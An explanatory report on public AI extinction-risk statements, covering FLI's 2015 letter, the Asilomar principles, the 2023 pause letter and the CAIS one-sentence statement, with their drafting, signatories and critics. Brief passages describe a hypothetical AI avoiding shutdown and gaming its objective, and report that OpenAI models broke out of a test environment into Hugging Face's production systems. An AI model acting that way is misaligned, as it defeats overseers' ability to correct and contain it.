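# How AI researchers' public statements on extinction risk are made and received

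## What signed statements are for and how they are put together

Since 2023, scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence have publicly warned several times that the technology could kill everyone. Most of the best-known warnings are signed statements. Some are open letters, which are public texts that usually contain an argument and a demand. Others are a single sentence, limited to one claim so that people who disagree on other points can still sign. The people who sign are called signatories, and they do not necessarily agree with every line.

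### The terms, and the argument for worry

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their power over their own future, for instance by living under AI systems that nobody can remove. Someone could think existential risk is large but extinction is unlikely.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It could lead to extinction but need not, and extinction could also happen without it, for example if a person used an obedient system to design a pathogen. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including persuasion and strategy as well as mathematics and coding.

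The basic argument for worry is older than the recent warnings. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out most of it. People have trouble writing down what they want. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Avoiding shutdown is also useful to a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task, because it can't complete the task while it is off. So is gathering resources, which help with almost any task. None of this requires malice. While the system is weak, people notice the mistake and fix it. If it plans and persuades far better than they do, they may not get the chance, and a badly chosen goal could then kill them. The paper does not estimate how likely this is, but it compares research on the problem to home insurance, which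 is worth buying as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible.

Much of the disagreement is about whether real systems will pursue goals this single-mindedly, and whether they will become so much more capable than people that mistakes become permanent. Russell and colleagues themselves quoted a 2008–09 panel of the field's main scientific association, the AAAI, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (rapid, sustained self-improvement) but still wanted more research. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who co-chaired that panel, argued in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that giving a system more resources does not produce an explosive gain in ability. He also thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, a doubt that later progress has weakened.

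### Two organisers and two early texts

Two American nonprofits organised the big statements of 2023 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 by the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to its *About us* page, volunteers ran it at first, and its mission is to steer powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks", including those of biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

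The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is younger and narrower. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, and Oliver Zhang founded it in San Francisco in 2022. Much of its work is research and education rather than campaigning, and its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* lists technical papers, a computing cluster and courses for newcomers to the field. CAIS wrote in its newsletter that it intended its 2023 statement to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas FLI had used its letter that spring to call for a pause in training.

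The Future of Life Institute's first letter on AI came out of a private meeting of about 70 researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. No journalists attended, and under the rules described in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nobody could share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. The letter appeared on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that over 70 scientists and safety researchers had already signed it. More than 11,000 people have signed since.

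The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It is mostly praise for recent progress, hope of eradicating disease and poverty, and a recommendation for more research, with one phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not contain the words extinction, existential or superintelligence. Extreme risk comes up only in the attached research agenda, a paper of the same title by Russell and colleagues, mainly in the closing pages as a set of questions worth studying.

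That mildness allowed people who agreed on very little to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on superintelligence, signed, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic about extinction risk. Another signatory, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, later published an article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", which MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* rebutted. A 2015 signature therefore does not show that the signer thought AI might kill everyone.

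Some reporters made roughly that mistake within days. Popular Science complained that CNET and BBC News had turned the letter into a call to protect humanity from machines, without interviewing anyone who had helped write it. Selman told the magazine that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and Krakovna was alarmed at the coverage. Yet FLI's launch post, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed both outlets among its sample coverage. Then Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, and Popular Science had to add a note that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The headlines overstated the letter, but they were closer than its text to what some of the people behind it feared.

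Two years later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentioned extreme risk in the text itself. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. Before a conference at Asilomar, California, staff condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list of principles and surveyed attendees. Small groups at the meeting then rewrote the list, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. After a final survey, FLI kept only wording that at least 90% of participants supported.

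The final list in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 principles. Most cover subjects such as research funding, privacy and autonomous weapons, but the last five concern the longer term. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential" risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and principle 23 would allow superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

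The wording is conditional, which probably helps to explain the 90%. A researcher who thinks the expected impact of existential risk is close to zero can accept principle 21 while doing almost nothing about the risk. The text gives no probability or date and does not mention extinction. Principle 23 allows superintelligence to be built, whereas FLI sought a ban in 2025.

Even so, the longer-term section bothered some who signed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that nobody should assume upper limits on future AI. But he took it to imply that superhuman AI was close, and called this "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job loss. His objection is an early version of what this report calls the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from AI's present harms. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist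 at the University of Louisville, drew the opposite lesson from the same principle, that AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

### The organiser's choices

An organiser has to decide early whether a statement will make a claim or a demand. A claim that a risk deserves attention is easier to sign because it commits nobody to a policy, but this also lets a government agree with it and do nothing. A demand gives officials a specific action to take, which opponents can then attack. When FLI called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to carry out. Zvi collected the exchange in *New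 Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and sided with Tegmark.

Length is a similar problem, since every added sentence is one more thing for a potential signatory to dislike. The extinction statement of May 2023 has 22 words because, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks said that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". A page-long letter has room for an argument, but somebody then has to explain it, and the signatories may not share the explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) opens with a disclaimer to that effect.

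The choice of whom to approach first also matters, because people asked later look at who has already signed. When the journal *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) as a letter, its editor listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, comes first, followed by the president of the AAAI and the two chairs of its panel on long-term futures. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the press quoted, are 37th and 46th.

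Organizers check signatures because one person who denies having signed can attract more press coverage than the many who did sign. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had this problem in March 2023, when false names appeared on its pause letter. FLI now confirms every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public. CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

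Organisers can publish names as they arrive or hold them until launch, and they can let reporters choose the story or suggest one themselves. In 2015 FLI kept the press away from its meeting and then disliked the headlines. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote its own headline for its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which included the words "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This went further than the signed statement, which ranked AI beside nuclear war as a priority but did not claim that the two dangers were the same size. CAIS also grouped the signatories in ways that a reporter could easily quote (Turing Award winners, textbook authors, the two most cited computer scientists) and pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

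### Common knowledge and the cost of speaking first

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Many researchers may worry about extinction but think that hardly anyone else does. The worry is then widespread but not common knowledge, and anyone who voices it expects to look odd.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was partly meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Hendrycks, in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, called the launch a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such concerns only in private.

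Speaking out alone can require a large personal sacrifice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 specifically to speak freely about risk, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and few people are in a position to do that. An organiser can make speaking out easier by collecting names privately. Each person hears in confidence who else has agreed, and all the names appear at once, so nobody has to go first in public. An employer or critic who wants to single out one signatory then has to explain why the others deserve different treatment.

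In an invented example, ten researchers all worry about extinction from AI. Each will speak publicly only if at least a certain number of the other nine do, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7.

Suppose the ten researchers speak up one at a time. The one with threshold 0 goes first, followed by the one who needs one other person to have spoken, and then the one who needs two. The process stops at three because the next most willing researcher needs four. An outsider would count three worried researchers out of ten, and the seven who kept quiet might do the same.

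Now suppose an organiser asks all ten in private and publishes the names together. Each would be signing with nine others, more than even the most cautious requires, so all ten sign, although none of them is more worried than before.

Adding a demand to the statement can undo this. Suppose the organiser adds a policy that three people, with thresholds 4, 4 and 5, cannot accept. Seven names remain, so each person has six co-signers, and the one who needs seven withdraws. That leaves five co-signers each, so both of the people who need six withdraw. The four who remain have three co-signers each, so the one who needs five withdraws too. Only the three researchers who would have spoken anyway are left, so the organiser has lost seven names over a policy that three people could not accept.

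Some names on a signed statement count for far more than others. A long list can make signing feel safer for people who already agree, but it can also put pressure on people who have doubts. Readers see who signed but usually not how many people the organiser asked, so they can't tell what share agreed to sign. The signatures also aren't independent assessments, because the signatories have read many of the same papers and seen the same names on the list.

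### Belief, willingness to act and trust

A warning can change what people believe about the risk, what they are willing to do about it, and how far they trust the people who gave it. These effects are easy to confuse. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, which measures belief. The poll that FLI released with its 2025 statement, in which 64% agreed with holding off on superintelligence, measures support for a policy. We can't infer either result from the other, since a person might favour delay because of jobs, or might fear extinction and think a ban hopeless.

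Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology when their own people had such grave fears about it. That is a fair question about the speakers, but a reader can distrust an executive's motives and still think the executive is right about the danger.

Persuasion researchers use the term "source credibility" for how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. People who warn about AI often seem stronger on one than the other. The head of a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, knows a great deal about the technology but also makes money from it.

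A framing effect is a change in people's answers that comes from how someone words or presents a matter. Telling one group that humanity has a 1% chance of extinction and another that it has a 99% chance of survival isolates this effect, because the facts are identical. Comparisons between real AI warnings rarely hold the facts constant. If a pollster replaces "extinction" with "existential risk" and the answers change, some people may have reacted to the wording, but others may have answered a different question.

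## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 earlier that month, and ChatGPT had been public for about four months. FLI's 2015 and 2017 texts had mostly asked for research and careful planning, which required very little of companies, but the 2023 letter made a demand that companies would have to meet or refuse.

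### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about 600 words, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The halt was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Existing products could stay on the market, and research on smaller systems could continue.

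During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, under independent audit. FLI wanted any system that followed the rules to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". As a precedent, it cited an OECD principle that sets a much lower standard, under which AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". FLI also listed measures that would outlast the pause: dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to help people recognise AI-made material, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

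The Future of Life Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. In its FAQ of 31 March, it proposed the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name the threshold. OpenAI had kept most details of GPT-4's training secret, so outsiders could not easily have worked one out.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of two works in a footnote. FLI came closest to the subject when it asked whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Those two questions take up 23 words, about 4% of the text, and appear in a run of four with two others about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

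But these lines matter more than their word count suggests. They are the most vivid in the letter, and they help explain why FLI wanted to stop systems beyond GPT-4 in particular, since propaganda and job losses don't obviously require anything more powerful. Most of the longer-lasting measures, however, would appeal to someone who had never thought about extinction.

### Collecting the names

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication.

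Besides Bengio and Russell, the letter's signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three research scientists at Google's DeepMind. Bart Selman, who in 2015 had played down the idea of an AI takeover, also signed. Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet had not signed.

FLI had planned to keep the letter under embargo until launch, but people shared it on social media early, and pranksters began adding names. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top before the embargo lifted. Gorrell pointed out in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop work. FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had tightened its checks as soon as it found out. Altman's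 name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports fake signatures for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun of Meta.

The fake signatures also cast doubt on the genuine ones. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names and did not trust any of the list. A Reuters reporter had to confirm that Musk had signed, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, vouched for Bengio and Harari. FLI then kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could check them. It later adopted its present rules for checking names.

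The backlog probably explains why published signature counts differ so much. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and press reports two days later gave more than 1,800. The Future of Life Institute's count was 27,565 on 5 May, and the web version of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* showed 31,810 in 2026. Yet Struckman and Kupiec, also writing in May 2023, put the number at over 50,000.

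While FLI was holding names back, the number of names submitted was higher than the number it had accepted. Vice reported more than 30,000 signers in the letter's first week, when the page displayed fewer than 2,000, so the queue may already have been long. The students at MIT may have used the number of submissions, which would include duplicates and fake names such as "Xi Jinping", but they give no source for their figure. About 30,000 is the safer estimate of how many people actually signed.

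### What the signatories meant

Some signatories distanced themselves from the letter within days. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of language models, said the letter wasn't perfect but that "the spirit is right". Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day and then told Murray, who was writing for the university, that he doubted a real pause could be carried out.

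Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec studied this more systematically in a paper for an MIT course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 signatories and offered online forms to people who did not have time to talk.

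Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone on the list had expected one. A large majority of signatories also did not share what one anonymous respondent called "the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics at the University of the Witwatersrand, said one never agrees with everything in such a document, but he had weighed it up and on average it matched what he believed.

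The signatories mainly wanted to get somebody's attention. Some had the developers in mind, whom they saw as caught in a race that no company could safely leave on its own. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Perilli found this implausible because he thought a person who expects to be the one to deliver artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can) would not let a group of researchers get in the way.

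Others hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. As far as Struckman and Kupiec could tell, every interviewee wanted to improve the public's understanding of AI. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who researches how models behave in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed.

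The interviewees' worries were mostly about the present or near future, including misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label training data, and the power of a few companies. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about existential risk. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

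In the interviews, greater fear of extinction did not consistently go with support for stricter rules. Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us", yet he was one of three respondents who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would go far beyond a six-month pause. Perilli had signed a letter asking companies to stop, but he told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. All the respondents thought AI was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market.

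The study's findings can't be generalized to all 30,000 or so signatories. It was not peer-reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They heard only from people who had signed, and about three-quarters of those they emailed did not take part. MIT is overrepresented by design. FLI had personally recruited many of the early signatories, who may have had different reasons for signing than people who found the form online. Neither questionnaire included a question about extinction, so the finding on apocalyptic scenarios rests on what people chose to bring up. Struckman and Kupiec report it as "a large majority" without a count.

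Even a few cases show that a signature could mean very little agreement. These cases are reliable because the interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists Vardi among its most prominent signatories without noting that he rejected most of the text. FLI wrote in its FAQ that signatories did not all agree "a hundred percent" and that this was fine. It probably is fine for a coalition, but it means that nobody can use the list to estimate how many experts feared losing control of AI, or even how many wanted a pause.

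### Objections and replies

Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers FLI had cited. The letter opens by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and a footnote lists twelve works in support. Several are about advanced AI escaping human control, but the first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. They describe these models as stitching together likely sequences of words without understanding them.

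Bender objected, in posts quoted by Vice, that the paper was about the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, not about AI becoming too powerful. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a similar complaint. Her paper, which the letter also cited, argued that AI already in use could worsen existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that.

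Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them, not the whole letter. But the researchers who objected were disputing that sentence. Neither paper depended on human-competitive intelligence, so FLI had cited real evidence of risk to support a claim about a different kind of system. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, whose work is cited in the same footnote, stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

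The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors also published a joint statement, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the machine's output, when the urgent problem is companies that exploit workers and centralise power. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they instead called for regulation to ensure transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices.

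The statement reproduced in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) calls FLI a "longtermist" organisation. Longtermism is the view that shaping the far future is among the most important moral priorities. The four wrote that they were not surprised by such a letter from FLI but were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it. That was a reasonable reaction to the list, but it would have been a mistake to read Vardi's and Baeza-Yates's signatures as support for FLI's outlook.

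FLI denied that it was ignoring present harms. Its FAQ named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and effects on labour, pointed to FLI's support for the EU's AI law, and said the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". Researchers later tested the distraction hypothesis experimentally. FLI's answer did not address Gebru's narrower point that a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would do nothing about the problems of GPT-4 itself.

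The critics also asked who stood to gain. Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. Musk had signed the letter, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest donor on FLI's list. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow a competitor "quite hilarious", and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Musk's interests are a good reason to give less weight to his signature, but they are much weaker evidence of why Bengio or Russell signed.

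Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went through FLI's questions in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were three of the main risks, but thought FLI had chosen the speculative version of each. On propaganda, they argued that producing false text was already easy and that spreading it was the hard part. They worried more about people relying on chatbots that make mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than make all work obsolete. They accepted that somebody should think about long-term risks, but said focusing on them had diverted resources from security flaws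 in existing chatbots, which attackers could exploit without any leap in AI capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that containment could work. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, many people know how to build them, and a model comparable to GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules suited to each use, such as search or medicine. The argument about cost is stronger against a permanent ban than against FLI's proposal, which did not cover small models and applied to the few companies able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

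Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between speculative and real harms has also become harder to maintain. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a security breach, a kind of harm they wanted people to take seriously. But the models did the hacking themselves, and one of them was a more capable system that OpenAI had not yet released.

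Another common objection was that a pause would let other countries catch up. FLI answered in its FAQ that six months was too short for that. But it also conceded there that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it had asked in the letter for a pause of "at least" six. A pause long enough to put those measures in place would also have given rivals more time.

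Some people who shared FLI's fears rejected its remedy. Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, thought the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign, but was at first glad that it existed. By October 2025 he regarded that reaction as a mistake. He thought the letter had weakened the better statement that CAIS published two months later, and that opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, assuming they all wanted a pause. Zvi does not measure this damage, and other events also affected the debate in those years. His explanation is plausible, though, because people can easily remember a specific demand and attribute it to others who never made it.

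Critics objected to different parts of the FLI letter, and each objection gave them a reason to reject the whole. Bender objected to the opening sentence, Mitchell to the undefined threshold, Kapoor and Narayanan to the four questions, and Zvi to the policy. Vardi had at least as many objections but signed anyway. In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, signed this one. Because the CAIS statement was shorter and also dropped the demand for a pause, we can't tell from the comparison whether the length or the demand had kept people from signing the earlier letter.

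### What happened to the demand

No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious about AI but afraid of being called "Luddite scaremongers". He was overwhelmed by how well this had worked. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, he blamed the companies' refusal to stop on competition, which he called "a race to the bottom", but still considered the letter a success.

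Tegmark's account fits what Struckman and Kupiec heard from the signatories, so the chief organiser and many signatories saw the demand largely as a way to get a hearing. Critics who showed that the pause was vague or unenforceable were answering what FLI had written, but their criticism would not have troubled a signatory like Kwon, who mostly wanted the letter to draw attention.

The letter certainly drew attention. In its first week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed it, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its AI ethics framework. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists developments since the letter, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. It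 is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the EU law was already in draft, ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before March, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the CAIS statement both followed within ten weeks.

Marcus was less impressed. In the same FLI release, he complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and pointed out that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. Reiner thought the letter might have slowed companies a little but admitted that it was impossible to know. The Decoder concluded in October 2025 that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

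By the summer of 2026, even people inside the companies were publicly worried about that pace, and many of them signed their own letter. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

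## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should ..." It gave no argument and asked nothing of companies, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. FLI's pause letter, published two months earlier, had asked companies to stop training their largest models and had not used the word "extinction".

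### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using one sentence instead of a longer letter, so that more people could agree to it. He had learned about deep learning in 2012 from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and gone to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, already worried that superintelligence could cause extinction. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about the risk. For most of his time in the field, he said, the topic was "taboo", and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

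CAIS showed the text first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Starting with Hinton probably helped, because an engineer might hesitate to sign something from a nonprofit founded only the year before. CAIS wrote in its launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that it hoped to move the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

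Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave reporters several reasons for leaving out a remedy. He worried that a long menu of policies would dilute the message. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Hendrycks also thought "people might object to small details" in a longer text. He told The Washington Post that people had to acknowledge the stakes before they could usefully discuss policy, according to *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), The Spokesman-Review's reprint of the Post's story.

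He was surely right about the objections. Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the pause letter, while Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", yet all three signed the CAIS sentence. It is less clear that agreeing on the stakes made policy easier to discuss, since the sentence brought them no closer to agreeing on whether to pause.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did have policies in mind. About a week after the statement, it wrote favourably in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* about making AI developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause and letting people override automated decisions. Both ideas came from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, a research group best known for its work on present harms. If the statement had included these policies, especially liability, some executives might not have signed it.

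The press release gives Hendrycks's reasons for naming pandemics and nuclear war. Few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had cooperated to reduce, and called for "the same level of effort" on AI. He also compared the moment to the conversations among nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb.

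The statement does not mention climate change, and the press release does not explain why. Some readers guessed at the reason in the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction* at the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users work on existential risk. One thought AI had more in common with pathogens and nuclear weapons than with climate change, because fewer actors are involved and the harm could come suddenly. Another expected that if climate change were included, the American left would think CAIS was belittling it, and the right would conclude that AI risk was just as fake. A third regretted the omission. This reader thought climate was the one major risk the world was handling well, so giving AI only as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war was "not very reassuring".

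CAIS wanted a few hundred prominent names rather than tens of thousands, so its email and personal checks were more manageable than FLI's. New names still appeared slowly after the launch because signatories had to confirm through a work email address, some missed the message, and staff had to decide who was prominent enough to list.

The statement has had two names from the start, which may be why some people believe that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later added "extinction" to the title. The press release calls it the "AI Extinction Statement", but when someone copied the page to an Australian mailing list in May 2023, under the subject line *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, its title was "Statement on AI Risk". CAIS still used that title in January 2026, and there is no good evidence of a change since.

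### What a signatory agrees to

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and then took much of it back. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the launch. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted he should have paid more attention to that word and decided he should learn not to sign group statements.

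Strictly speaking, Schneier had signed something he didn't believe. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that there is such a risk, and it makes no sense to mitigate a risk of zero. But his mistake is easy to understand. Most people fear pandemics and nuclear war because they could kill millions, and far fewer expect either to kill everyone. The sentence therefore lists an extinction risk alongside dangers that people mostly think of as smaller, and a reader who starts from the comparison can make the same mistake.

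The statement gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 can sign it, since with eight billion people alive that averages out to eight million deaths. So can someone who puts it at 1 in 2, though the two would probably want very different policies. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends taking even the lower figure seriously, arguing in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

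Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is loose, because flights are repeated events with a long record, and it isn't obvious what would count as one flight for AI. He also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the disaster is large enough, anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price thinks the worry is reasonable but irrelevant here, because the probabilities that people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His answer therefore depends on experts' estimates, which the CAIS statement doesn't include.

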